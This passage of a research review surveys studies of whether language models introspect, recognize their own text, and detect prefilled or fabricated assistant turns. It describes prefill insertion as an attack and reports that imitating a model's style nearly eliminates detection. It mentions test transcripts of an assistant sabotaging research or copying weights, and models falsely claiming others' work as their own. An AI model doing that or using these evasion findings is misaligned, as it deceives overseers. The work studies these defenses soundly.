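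This resolves an ambiguity in the forced-word experiment, where the injection could change both the intention and the surprisal of the word. It also distinguishes two reactions to the same prefill. Entropy rises while the model continues the text, whether or not it has to report anything, but the comparison behind the verdict seems to happen only when the task requires it.

One loophole remains. The model might make its comparison late and still express the result through the directions that represent surprisal. To test this, G. and Lindsey split the effect of the patch into two parts. At each layer they computed the attention output with the original cache and again with the patched cache. Let $d$ be the difference and $\Pi$ the projection onto the subspace spanned by the model's surprisal and entropy representations. Then

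$$d=\Pi d+(I-\Pi)d.$$

Adding only $\Pi d$ left the verdict the same as with no patch. Adding only the rest, $(I-\Pi)d$, reproduced the full effect. The team couldn't split the cached keys and values directly because these occupy a different space from the residual stream, where the team had found the surprisal representations.

The result is good evidence that the verdict doesn't need the surprisal representations the researchers had identified. It can't exclude a surprisal signal in another form, since the subspace came from averages of activations sorted by surprisal and entropy. It also fits poorly with G.'s steering experiment, in which moving the same model's activations along an entropy direction changed whether it claimed to have written a summary. The model may use different evidence in the two tasks. A summary's topic comes from the text it summarizes, so the model makes no free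 choice of topic that it could compare the summary with.

It is less certain what the model compares the answer with. The cached entries at the user's message hold the request as well as any plan for answering it. After the patch, those entries represent a question about haggis, while the answer may be about pizza. A reader with no stored plan would notice the mismatch, and a model that recomputed its answer from the patched entries would also expect haggis. Late patching therefore shows that the information is at the user's message and when the model uses it, but not whether the model retrieves a stored intention or works one out again.

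In the unpatched trials, the model flagged "haggis" even though it is a good answer to "Think of a food", which suggests that the model had some expectation about what it would have chosen. But "Haggis is" is also an abrupt way to begin an answer, so the phrasing may have contributed.

### Inference or direct access

A model that correctly disavows a word may have direct access to an earlier internal state, or it may infer from the available text that something is wrong. Most of the dispute over which explanation is right concerns another of Lindsey's experiments, in which he told models that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into their activations and asked whether they noticed one. At the best injection layer and strength, Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the injected concept about 20 percent of the time.

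Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated this test with 821 concepts on two large open-weight models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Counting only coherent answers, detection peaked at 53.9 percent in Qwen and 31.7 percent in Llama. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). Both were much worse at naming the concept, peaking at 13.9 percent in Qwen and 12.9 percent in Llama, and about three-quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that these models detect that something unusual has happened but do not reliably detect what it was.

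To look for direct access, they showed a steered model a transcript and asked whether the other model in it had received an injection. The steered model had no evidence about the other model, so if it answered yes as often as it did about itself, its reports about itself would look like a general tendency to say yes under steering. At many layers, it answered yes as often for the other model as for itself. At some early layers, however, it reported far more injections in itself, and an earlier version of the paper took this gap as evidence for direct access.

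The two prompts also differed in length. When Lederman and Mahowald rewrote the long prompt so that the transcript described the model itself, reports at the early layers dropped to about the level of the third-person condition. They then tried a short prompt about a second model called "Chat". Reports about Chat were much more frequent than in the long version, but often still significantly less frequent than the model's reports about itself. That gap favors direct access. But they say they have lost confidence in their earlier interpretation, because the outcome depends so much on wording and the prompt used an unfamiliar speaker role.

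In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) criticize the same experiment on different grounds. In Lindsey's test, "someone altered my activations" and "my state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so correct answers can't show which of them the model detects. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, without altering its activations. When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could choose only between an injection and no injection, they frequently called these trials injections. Adding a third option, for manipulation through text, didn't help. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the option for altered activations, while Qwen mostly reported no intervention.

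*Latent Introspection* (2026) replies that a manipulated prompt also changes the hidden states, so a model that confuses this with direct manipulation of those states may have access to them and be wrong only about the source of the change. In the paper's tests, Qwen-32B had to pick the injected concept from a list of nine. Its answers carried between 0.52 and 1.66 bits of information about the concept, depending on the condition. Perfect answers would carry 3.17 bits if the nine concepts were equally common. The experimenters had steered the model only earlier in the conversation, so the KV cache must have preserved something about the concept. Lederman and Mahowald accept that the concept persists but doubt that this shows recognition, because a preserved concept can make its own name more likely without the model registering that anyone put it there.

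These criticisms apply only partly to the forced-word experiment. A mechanism that detected only that something was unusual would not be expected to respond differently to a matching concept and a random one, so the content of the injection must matter. But the matching concept may simply make the forced word seem less odd. The model would then accept "bread" because it fits, without representing that it had planned the word. Singh and colleagues hold that introspection in the strong sense requires a representation about another representation, such as "I had planned to say something else". A mechanism that compared each word with a prediction and apologized whenever they differed could behave the same way without such a representation.

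Whether a model checks a stored intention or infers what it would have said may matter less for detecting inserted text than for claims about self-awareness. Inference is enough if it predicts well what the model would have said. Another reader could also judge that "bread" is an odd reply to a sentence about trains, but the model has a better estimate of its own likely replies.

### Prompts, models and artificial states

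Wording affects more than the third-person tests. Lederman and Mahowald gave Qwen the same setup but told it that they could give it the feeling of having hands. Under one strong injection, it reported feeling hands 29 percent of the time. It also agreed in 16.3 percent of coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At that layer, it reported injected thoughts more often than it gave either of these answers, so a tendency to agree can't explain all of those reports, but it can increase their number.

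*Introspection or entropy*, a LessWrong forum post covering 14 open-weight models, attributes the shifts between yes and no to how confident the model was before the injection. If the model barely favored "no", a small disturbance could change its answer. A forced choice between "intended" and "accident" could have the same weakness, which makes the random-concept control especially important in Lindsey's experiment. The choice of question also matters for inserted text. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B denied tampering about 98 percent of the time with or without a harmful prefill.

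Some evidence suggests that the underlying ability is more robust than individual prompts show. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes separate work in which light fine-tuning raised the detection of steering to as much as 95.5 percent, and argues that ordinary prompting understates what models can do. In the open-weight models it studied, it found moderate detection rates with no false positives across diverse prompts, and found that the ability came from post-training. These results all concern concepts injected into a model's activations, however, and a model that can detect those may not be able to detect inserted text.

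One of Lederman and Mahowald's experiments combined the two. In the original setup, the model acknowledges the instructions with "Ok." They replaced this with a concept word such as "Bread.", creating a fabricated turn that was plainly out of place. Neither model then reported an injected thought when there was none. When the experimenters also injected the matching concept, the visible word helped the models name the concept far more than it helped them notice the injection. At one layer, Qwen's correct identifications rose from 6.1 to 23.8 percent, while the largest gain in detection at any layer was 11.4 points. So an odd word in its own turn was not enough to make either model report interference with its thoughts, though the experimenters didn't ask the models whether they had written the word.

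The interventions are artificial, and Lindsey says it is unclear how the results translate to more natural conditions. An injected vector can put the network into a state that no text would produce. KV patching is milder because every cached entry comes from a real prompt, but the answer's activations still belong to a different question from the one in the cache. The forced words are also artificial, because a random word is about as far from a likely reply as an insertion can get. An ordinary prefill such as "The answer is" is hard to distinguish from a genuine opening by surprisal, and it doesn't conflict with the model's plan either.

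The forced-word experiment also needs independent replication. Researchers outside Anthropic can't intervene on Claude's activations. Lederman and Mahowald repeated the injected-thought test instead, as did Singh and colleagues. The closest counterpart on an open-weight model is the patching study by G. and Lindsey, but it shares an author with the original experiment and uses only one model and eight pairs of prompts.

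## Recognizing one's own writing

A stored intention helps only with a reply from the current conversation. If a user pastes a text into a message and asks whether the model wrote it, the cache holds no earlier prediction of that text. The model has to judge by how the text reads or, if it knows the task, by what it would have written itself. *AwarenessBench* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive abilities in language models, calls this "amnesic authorship attribution" because it relies on regularities in the text rather than on recall. Style is also a cue inside assistant turns, so how well models can use it matters there too.

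### The paired test and the single-text test

In a paired test, the experimenter shows the model its own answer and another author's answer to the same task, then asks which one it wrote. Random guessing would be correct 50 percent of the time. Because models often favor one position, experimenters usually show each pair in both orders.

In a single-text test, the model is shown one answer and asked, "Did you write this?" Raw accuracy depends on the share of texts that the model wrote. If it wrote one text in ten, it can score 90 percent by always answering "no". Balanced accuracy averages the model's accuracy on its own texts and its accuracy on other texts, so always answering "no" scores 50 percent.

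Differences in length, quality and formatting can distort paired tests. A model that always picks the longer text as its own will seem to recognize its own writing if its texts are usually longer, and will score below chance if they are usually shorter. Single-text tests avoid the direct comparison, but their results depend on how readily a model labels text as its own.

A model can also tell two styles apart without knowing which one is its own. *AwarenessBench* therefore tests these abilities separately. In one task, the model sees a human continuation of a text alongside its own and has to identify which author it is. In the other, it matches new texts to the same two authors, which it could do without knowing that it is one of them.

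### The first studies

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 could distinguish their own summaries of news articles from those written by humans and the other models. GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. All three models found human summaries the easiest to distinguish from their own, and Llama 2 couldn't tell its summaries from those of the two GPT models. When the models were shown one summary at a time and asked whether they had written it, only GPT-4 did noticeably better than chance. It gave "yes" a very low probability even for its own summaries, so the researchers could detect this recognition only by comparing its confidence across summaries.

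The same study measured self-preference, the tendency to rate one's own output above other texts that humans consider equally good. After fine-tuning on pairs from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 recognized their own summaries more than 90 percent of the time. Across the fine-tuned models, self-preference rose roughly in line with recognition. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that this correlation can't prove recognition causes the preference. They also labeled each summary with its author, then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched their preference to the summary falsely labeled as theirs, so beliefs about authorship can influence judgments of quality.

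In *Self-Recognition in Language Models*, Davidson, Surkov and colleagues (2024) adapted the security question to test whether models recognize their own answers. Models wrote questions intended to reveal their identity, and each model then had to pick out its own answer from two, three or five. Some questions led to more than 90 percent accuracy, but the answers were often identifiable by a standard preamble, a refusal or unusual formatting. Models did no better on the questions they had written themselves, so they apparently couldn't predict what would make their answers recognizable. Lindsey summarizes the study as showing that models chose the answer they considered best, regardless of which model had written it.

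### Tests on newer models

In *Know Thyself?* (2025), Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues tested whether ten models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, could recognize their own writing among essays, stories and explanations. Each model wrote a tenth of the texts, so always answering "no" would score 90 percent. Average accuracy was 82.1 percent on texts of about 100 words and 72.3 percent on texts of about 500. Bai and colleagues conclude that models consistently fail at self-recognition.

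That conclusion is stronger than the accuracy figures justify, because the baseline is 90 percent. A model that answered "yes" for 60 percent of its own texts and 30 percent of everyone else's would have a balanced accuracy of 65 percent, but a raw accuracy of only 69 percent in this mix. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, would be 0.28, and Bai and colleagues treat scores below 0.30 as failure. A model with a moderate ability to recognize its own writing could therefore miss both the accuracy baseline and the F1 threshold.

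In a second task, models had to name the author of a text from a list of all ten models. They were right between 10 and 11 percent of the time, about what guessing would achieve. On the longer texts, 97.7 percent of their answers named a GPT or Claude model, although those families had written only 40 percent of the texts. The models' reasoning often associated good writing with these families. The task also requires a model to know its own name, and in one case GPT-5 dismissed "gpt-5" as a model that didn't exist yet.

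Tests on code show more clearly which cues models use. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested whether five commercial models could identify their own solutions to short Python problems. In the single-text test, balanced accuracy was between 49 and 58 percent for every model and benchmark. GPT-5 gave no "yes" answers in 1,668 trials. Accuracy in the paired test varied far more, but it closely followed the length of the solutions.

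| Model looking for its own code | Other author | Pairs in which its own code was longer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Grok 4 Fast | 97% | 81.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-V3 | 89% | 83.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5 | 33% | 31.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-5 | 6% | 30.5% |

Barkhordar and Thapa then removed comments, documentation and type hints from the code and gave local variables neutral names. GPT-5's accuracy at telling its own code from Grok's fell from 81.9 to 45.2 percent. A simple classifier trained on the code still separated the same pairs 93.9 percent of the time, so the code still contained plenty of evidence about authorship that GPT-5 didn't use when asked.

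Models can also attribute a style to the wrong model. When GPT-5.3-Codex had to say which of two solutions Claude Opus 4.6 wrote, it was right only 7.8 percent of the time. It usually picked the solution with documentation. That would have been a good guess for Claude Haiku 4.5, which documented 98 percent of its solutions, but Opus documented only 7 of 257.

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, attribute much of the disagreement between earlier studies to the choice of test. Across 21 models and four kinds of task, paired tests gave higher median accuracy and a wider spread than single-text tests. They also confirmed that models tend to claim text they consider good. In paired tests, accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points for every 100 points a model led the other author on Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes. Models often scored below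 chance against stronger writers.

Perceived quality doesn't fully explain the models' accuracy. St. Amand and colleagues estimated how accurate models would be in the paired test if the other author were equally rated, and 21 of 23 model configurations came out above 50 percent, 17 of them by a statistically clear margin. However, the team didn't control for length or correctness, and a model's overall rating is a poor guide to the quality of a single answer, so these estimates are weak evidence that models recognize their own style.

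### Why models prefer their own text

A model may rate its own answer highly because the answer is better. To separate bias from quality, *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares each model's scores with those of three reference models. It finds that answer style and the judging model's post-training data both influence self-preference.

Wataoka and Takahashi (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that a model favors its own text because that text is familiar, which doesn't require the model to recognize it as its own. They measured familiarity by perplexity, the exponential of a text's average surprisal per token, which is lower for more predictable text. Model judges gave low-perplexity answers higher ratings than humans did, whether or not the judge had written them.

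Barkhordar and Thapa found that one case of self-preference had a simpler cause, a preference for documented code. Claude Haiku chose its own code over DeepSeek's 75.2 percent of the time, but two other judges also chose Haiku's code about 64 percent of the time. Haiku favored documented code even when it had written neither solution, and its self-preference disappeared after the researchers stripped the code.

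Recognition can still contribute to a model's preference for its own text. St. Amand and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to identify its own text and then had it rank answers from several models. Its own answers moved up by an average of 0.76 places. When they trained it to claim a Qwen model's text instead, Qwen's answers moved up by 1.14 places. The model ranked the text it had learned to claim higher, even when the claim was false. But Llama 3.1 8B moved its own answers down under most training conditions.

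### Finding and testing a "self" vector

In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2024) examined a model's internals while it judged authorship, after first checking that it could recognize its own writing to some degree. With texts cut to equal length, the chat model could still tell its own texts from human ones in paired tests, but it largely lost the ability to tell them from other chat models' texts. When shown a single text that was either its own or a human's, it scored between 52.3 and 65.8 percent on four datasets, while the base model stayed within two points of 50 percent.

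They attribute the difference to post-training, during which the chat model could learn what its output is like. Before they equalized the lengths, both models used length as a cue. The chat model correctly took longer texts to be its own, but the base model took shorter ones to be its own.

To find a representation of authorship, they began with 734 pairs of human and model texts on which the chat model had been confident and correct. They asked about each text again with two options, such as "I wrote it" and "Another author wrote it", and balanced which letter stood for which answer. They kept the 290 pairs for which the model judged both texts correctly. Then they averaged the residual-stream activations over the model's own texts and over the human texts, and subtracted:

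$$v=\bar h_{\text{own}}-\bar h_{\text{human}}.$$

This difference might also contain a preference for a particular answer word. The researchers therefore built a second vector $n$ from simple prompts that made the model output letters, "yes" or "no", or pronouns. After scaling $v$ to length one, they removed the part that pointed along $n$:

$$v'=v-\frac{v\cdot n}{n\cdot n}\,n.$$

The most effective version of the vector came from layer 16, about halfway through the network, at the last token before the answer. Adding it at a suitable strength made the model claim to have written every text in the test, including those by humans, while subtracting it made the model deny having written any of them, including its own. With the vector added, the model claimed a news report about election lawsuits that it had previously attributed to a journalist.

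Steering shows that the vector can change the answer, but the model might not normally use it. To check, Ackerman and Panickssery removed the component of the activation along this direction. With $\hat v$ as the vector at length one, the operation is

$$h'=h-(h\cdot\hat v)\,\hat v.$$

Claims of authorship fell from about 50 percent to under 30 percent, with no effect on answers to unrelated questions. In another test, adding the vector only to the tokens of the text under judgment, and not at the answer position, changed whether the model claimed the text. In the paired test, this could also switch which of the two texts the model chose.

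All these interventions change how readily the model claims a text, which is different from how well it recognizes its own. For example, a model that claims every text has a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, which is no better than chance. The closest test of recognition removed the vector from the texts themselves, which lowered the probability of the correct answer in only 53 to 58 percent of trials, where 50 percent would mean no effect. The model evidently uses other information as well.

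The vector also probably doesn't represent this particular model. The texts that activated it most were cheerful and conversational, while rude or technical passages aligned with the opposite direction. That pattern would fit almost any chat assistant, which is consistent with the model's trouble telling its own texts from those of other chat models. The vector may combine "this sounds like an assistant" with "I am the author", because Ackerman and Panickssery built it only from correct answers, in which the model's own texts always came with claims of authorship.

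### Does the verdict depend on perplexity?

On one dataset of text continuations, Llama-3-8B-Instruct could have told its own text from human text in 99 percent of pairs by choosing the one with lower perplexity. Yet Ackerman and Panickssery found almost no correlation between relative perplexity and the model's judgments. Across all datasets and authors, the correlation was at most 0.16, and it was usually in the wrong direction, with the model slightly more likely to claim text that had higher perplexity.

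Perplexity is also not a reliable cue for every model. In *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026), human summaries of news articles tended to have lower perplexity for Ministral-3-8B-Instruct than the model's own summaries did. Attributing the lower-perplexity summary to the model would therefore have misclassified much of its writing.

These findings may be compatible with Wataoka and Takahashi's account, because one study measured ratings of quality and the other measured claims of authorship. Familiarity could affect the ratings without determining the claims. G. and Lindsey suggest a mechanism in which an implicit route carries familiarity into the model's output probabilities and a separate, explicit route produces its statements about authorship. Their evidence for separate routes comes from the patching experiment, in which the model's verdict on a prefill didn't depend on its surprisal representations.

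That experiment doesn't settle the matter for pasted text, which has no stored question to compare it with. G. and Lindsey didn't test whether the "self" vector is part of that route, and they used a much larger Llama model than the one in which Ackerman and Panickssery found the vector. They also measured entropy rather than preference. A quality rating is an explicit answer, so it may not use the same route as entropy.

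Other results suggest that the two kinds of judgment overlap. G.'s entropy steering changed claims of authorship. In St. Amand and colleagues' paired tests, how often a model preferred its own text accounted for 61 to 89 percent of the variation in how often it recognized that text, depending on the task type. Both judgments might rely on quality. A direct test would use texts of equal quality but different perplexity, remove the "self" vector, and check whether claims of authorship change while preferences stay the same.

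### From a style to a particular turn

A recognizable style is evidence about what kind of author wrote a text, and it can reveal an inserted turn written in a different style. It can't show that the model produced the turn, since a pasted copy of the model's writing has the same style. It also can't reveal small edits, such as one changed figure in a genuine reply, because they leave the style intact.

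Current models get only weak evidence from style unless they have special training. In Barkhordar and Thapa's single-text test, Grok 4 Fast had the highest balanced accuracy, 58.2 percent on one benchmark. On that benchmark, it claimed to have written 89 percent of its own solutions and 72 percent of other models', so it was about two and a half times as likely to deny writing another model's code as its own. If one assistant turn in a hundred were inserted and the same rates applied, a denial would raise the probability of insertion from 1 percent to about 2.5 percent.

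Those rates may not carry over to assistant turns. When St. Amand and colleagues placed a single text in the assistant's turn, estimated accuracy against an equally rated author was within five points of chance for all 12 models in that analysis. Many models have trouble even when the question is about who spoke rather than about style. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked models, "Who wrote the message before this question?" Only seven of 25 answered "you" at least ten percentage points more often for their own messages than for messages from the user or the system.

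## How often frontier models detect inserted turns

Style alone gives a model only weak evidence about who wrote a single text. An inserted turn in a conversation can give more evidence, because it may also express an opinion the model doesn't hold, contradict the model's next answer or contain odd formatting. Wang and colleagues measured how often models detect such turns, first in short conversations built for the purpose and then in long agent transcripts.

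### A test built on trivial preferences

The test used trivial questions to avoid refusals, but the model had to take a consistent side on each. GPT-5 wrote 3,000 two-option questions, such as "Wildflower garden or a manicured lawn?", with instructions to avoid politics, moral dilemmas and anything with a factual answer. After the team removed duplicates, 1,527 remained.

GPT-5 then phrased each question in seven ways. The team kept a question for a given model only if the model chose the same option all seven times. Claude Opus 4.5 had 652 of these stable questions. Eight models accepted prefills and had at least 327 stable questions, enough to reliably distinguish a 60 percent rate from the 50 percent expected by chance. Because each model has its own set of questions, Wang and colleagues warn against comparing models directly.

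The insertions were unfinished reasoning, answer openings or fabricated turns. Opposite-direction text argued for the option the model normally rejects, and same-direction text argued for the one it prefers. In the main test, the model had written the insertions itself when told to argue for a given option, so they were probably closer to its own style than most text written by others would be.

After each insertion, the model finished its reply or answered a follow-up, and GPT-5 judged resistance from the model's final position. The team then asked the detection question, and the model had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

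The scores for resisting and detecting a fabricated turn can easily differ. Opus normally preferred the wildflower garden, but in one trial a fabricated turn gave the lawn as its choice. When the user asked for a final answer, Opus switched to wildflowers but treated the lawn answer as its own, explaining that its first answer had leaned toward what people conventionally value.

### Results for Claude Opus 4.5

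Opus detected 34 percent of the opposite-direction insertions in its reasoning, 35 percent of the inserted answer openings and 9 percent of the fabricated turns. It never classified genuine text as inserted. The reported balanced accuracy of 67.6 percent is the average of about 35 percent on inserted reasoning and 100 percent on genuine text. The same average for fabricated turns is about 55 percent, not far above chance.

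If insertions are rare, the absence of false alarms matters more than the modest detection rate. If there were about 650 controls, one for each stable question, zero errors would still be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 0.5 percent. Even at that rate, if one turn in a hundred contained inserted reasoning, a "not me" answer would raise the probability of insertion from 1 percent to about 43 percent. That is far stronger evidence than the denials in the single-text style tests, although a "me" answer would be only weak evidence against insertion.

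The next table breaks down opposite-direction insertions by whether the model detected them and whether it resisted them. The two middle rows are reported figures, and the others are calculated by subtraction using the detection rates.

| What Opus 4.5 did | Inserted reasoning | Answer opening | Fabricated turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detected and resisted | 24% | 7% | 5% |
| Detected but complied | 11% | 28% | 4% |
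| Resisted without detecting | 25% | 12% | 28% |
| Neither | 40% | 53% | 63% |

Total resistance to inserted reasoning was 48.6 percent. For answer openings, the table gives 19 percent, but a separate count of resisted replies in the paper implies about 11 percent. Opus usually went along with an answer opening even when it later said the words weren't its own. When an opening favors blockbusters over indie games, the easiest way to continue is with more praise for blockbusters. A fabricated turn, by contrast, is followed by a new question, which gives the model a natural place to change its answer.

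By these figures, Opus resisted about 68 percent of the inserted reasoning it detected and 38 percent of the inserted reasoning it missed. Recognizing an insertion may help the model resist it, but the influence could also run the other way, because the detection question came after the reply. Opus sometimes justified a "not me" answer by pointing out that the reasoning favored one option and its final answer the other, a contradiction that its resistance had created.

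Detection rates varied widely among the other models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected 89 percent of inserted reasoning and 66 percent of answer openings, well above Opus. Its false alarm rate was 2.6 percent for answer openings and 4 percent for fabricated turns. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3-coder and DeepSeek V3 detected almost nothing but still resisted some insertions. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detection accuracy and resistance was only 0.08.

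### How the question changes the detection rate

The standard question mentions prefill attacks, which tells the model what to look for. When the team asked only whether the model had written every word of its earlier turns, Opus's balanced accuracy was lower in every condition. It rose when Opus could reason before answering, and also when the question explained how prefills work and listed possible clues. For fabricated turns, these changes raised accuracy from near chance to 69–72 percent.

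The largest figures concern inserted reasoning. Opus detected 95 percent of it under the strongest elicitation, and balanced accuracy for opposite-direction text reached 96 percent when the model could reason first. (The comparison in the appendix starts from 72 percent with the standard question, not the 67.6 percent of the main results.)

Much of this success may come from an artifact, because the reasoning inserted for Claude appeared in the visible reply, after a thinking tag. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the reasons Opus gave in 2,322 successful detections. For inserted reasoning, Opus cited an unusual structure in 97 percent of cases, almost always that tag. For answer openings, it most often cited a mismatch in voice (77 percent), followed by claims to experiences or preferences that Opus said it doesn't have (57 percent). For fabricated turns, it again cited voice most often, and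 it cited a contradiction in half of its explanations. Tests of edited reasoning in open-weight models avoid the tag problem, because researchers can insert text into the model's actual reasoning.

The reasons a model gives for disowning a turn may not be the real ones, though. Opus disowned a reply about chewy sweets, saying that it normally admits it can't taste anything. But one of its genuine replies in the same study praised a ceramic mug for "the way it feels in your hands".

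A warning at the start of the conversation also helped. The team told Opus that some assistant text might be inserted and that it should refuse to be steered by words that weren't its own. Detection of opposite-direction text rose by 24 to 28 percentage points, and resistance rose by 17 to 45. But in conversations with a genuine earlier turn, the warning also raised the rate at which Opus abandoned its own answer from 1 to 12 percent.

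### Style affects detection, and preference affects resistance

To separate the effect of wording from that of opinion, the team had four other models rewrite the insertions in their own styles while keeping the arguments and the chosen option. They then used logistic regression to estimate the effect of each change as an odds ratio. A ratio of 2 means the change doubles the odds of an outcome, and a ratio of 1 means it has no effect.

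| Model | Effect of foreign wording on detection | Effect of opposing preference on detection | Effect of opposing preference on resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.73 | 1.74 | 32.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.73 | 1.77 | 16.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.7 | 1.72 (not significant) | 6.54 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.99 | 3.72 | 13.5 |

If an outcome starts at 10 percent, an odds ratio of 4.73 raises it to about 34 percent, 1.74 to 16 percent and 32.4 to 78 percent. So for Opus, foreign wording makes detection much more likely, while an opposing preference mainly makes resistance more likely. Foreign wording had only small effects on resistance, and their direction varied by model.

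The rule about detection held for Claude models but not for Gemini 3 Flash, which responded to the opinion rather than the wording. The rule about resistance held for all eight models. A simple explanation is that a model that prefers wildflowers tends to say "wildflowers" when it can answer again, which it can do without judging who wrote the earlier text. Opus also resisted more often on questions where its preference was more consistent, while its detection rate hardly changed.

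Imitating the model's style more closely nearly eliminated detection. The team showed each model five of its own replies and had it write the insertions in the same style. Detection by Opus fell from 34 to 6 percent for reasoning and from 35 and 9 percent to zero for the other two types. Sonnet 4.5 fell from 89 to 4 percent for reasoning. Resistance also fell, but by less. The visible tag was in the same place before and after this change, so it can't alone explain the 34 percent that Opus detected under the standard question. The tag probably matters most when the model has time to reason.

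Wang and colleagues also made the insertions less like the models' own writing, using pirate speech, capital letters with many exclamation points, or a babyish internet dialect. Sonnet 4.5 detected nearly all of them and Opus around nine in ten. Gemma 3 27B detected 1 percent of the insertions in capitals and 95.7 percent of those in the internet dialect. The researchers conclude that models which seemed unable to detect insertions hadn't seen text that was foreign enough. Gemma's results fit that explanation, but DeepSeek V3's give it little support, since the model accepted every pirate reply as its own and detected only 7.5 percent of the insertions in the internet dialect.

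On 331 higher-stakes items about moral judgments and traits such as power-seeking, Opus's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 48.7 to 86.8 percent, but its balanced accuracy at detecting it fell from 67.2 to 52.7 percent. When Opus objected, it usually called the question loaded or described the inserted text as its own mistake.

### Misaligned and ordinary agent transcripts

Evaluators mostly want to know how a model handles longer and more realistic histories. Some give the model a transcript in which the assistant is already doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research or copying a model's weights without permission, and check whether the model continues the behavior. The team built such a test from 500 synthetic transcripts, let each model add one message and then asked whether it had produced the earlier ones. Opus 4.5 answered that it had not for 88 percent of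 the transcripts.

This test doesn't measure a false-alarm rate, so a model that disowned everything would score 100 percent. The right control would be a transcript in which Opus itself had misbehaved just as badly, but such transcripts are hard to obtain. A model might also disown the actions because it disapproves of them, a problem that affects self-reports after any harmful prefill.

Genuine controls are easy to produce for ordinary work. Six models generated transcripts of software repairs from the benchmark SWE-bench, harmless agent tasks, and everyday chats. The agent tasks and chats came from Petri, a testing tool in which one language model plays the user and the environment for another. The models then judged who had written each transcript. When testing a Claude model, the team left out transcripts by other Claude models.

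| Balanced accuracy, standard question → question listing clues | SWE-bench | Agent tasks | Chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% → 76.7% | 50.0% → 73.2% | 52.3% → 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54.3% → 86.3% | 49.3% → 63.2% | 49.8% → 58.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.0% → 67.0% | 66.9% → 57.1% | 51.8% → 54.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% → 58.2% | 73.0% → 77.7% | 74.0% → 72.9% |

These results don't look like a general ability to recognize one's own turns, which should show up across tasks. Opus 4.5 did well on code and no better than chance on chats, while GPT-5.2 did the reverse. When the question didn't mention insertion, nearly every score was close to 50 percent, although Sonnet 4.5 reached 77.3 percent on SWE-bench. Opus 4.6 labeled almost every SWE-bench transcript as not its own, including most of the successful ones it had produced, so the 88 percent figure for misaligned transcripts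 needs a control.

Some models also tended to claim successful work as their own. Given a bug fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that ended with passing tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the work as its own and wrote, "I remember the whole thinking process." GPT-5.2 showed the same bias.

This bias can produce an above-chance score even if the model can't recognize its own transcripts. Suppose a model solves 80 percent of the tasks and the other models solve 50 percent. If it labels every successful transcript as its own and every failed one as another model's, it will be right about 80 percent of its own transcripts and 50 percent of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 65 percent. If the other models solve more tasks than it does, the same bias will push its score below chance.

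The hidden tags that the Inspect software added to GPT-5.2's messages were another false clue. Each tag contained an encoded message identifier, which the log viewer didn't show. Opus 4.5's attribution rate on chat transcripts was 34 percent with the tags and 10 percent after the team removed them. On SWE-bench, removing the tags raised the rate by 8.5 points, but that was only four of 47 transcripts. A researcher reading the transcripts in the viewer could not have explained either change.

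### The same conversations for every model

In the agent tests, each model judged a different mixture of transcripts. To compare models more fairly, the team took 198 conversations from two public datasets and replaced one assistant turn in each, usually with a reply from one of six language models. Several replacement methods and a set of unchanged controls brought the total to 2,772 items, and each of 14 models judged all of them.

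The models rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that a given turn came from a different source than the other assistant turns. The team scored these ratings by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen inserted turn gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen original one, so guessing gives 0.5. Opus 4.6 scored 0.80, Sonnet 4.5 0.76, Opus 4.5 0.75 and GPT-5.2 0.66. These scores exclude replacements from unrelated conversations, which are trivial to spot.

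GPT-4o-mini scored 0.36, meaning it rated the inserted turns as less suspicious than the originals. In one conversation about crime statistics, the original assistant was brief and casual, and the team inserted a formal list of resources written by GPT-4o-mini. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance that the list was inserted at 85 percent and noted the change in style, while GPT-4o-mini put it at 10 percent. A model that predicts polished lists from assistants may well rate casual, human-sounding turns as odd, though one example isn't enough to establish that.

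The comparison is fairer, but it doesn't require a model to know its own style. The original conversations date from 2022 and 2023, so the models being tested hadn't written the original turns either. To do well, a model only has to notice that one turn doesn't match the others, which a person could also do.

Opus 4.6 was poor at identifying inserted sentences, with an F1 score of 0.12 compared with 0.55 for GPT-4o-mini. Wang and colleagues interpret identifying these sentences as a separate ability, but the scoring could instead explain the low result. The team replaced whole turns, so the correct answer is every sentence in the turn, and a model that names only the most obvious one loses most of the credit.

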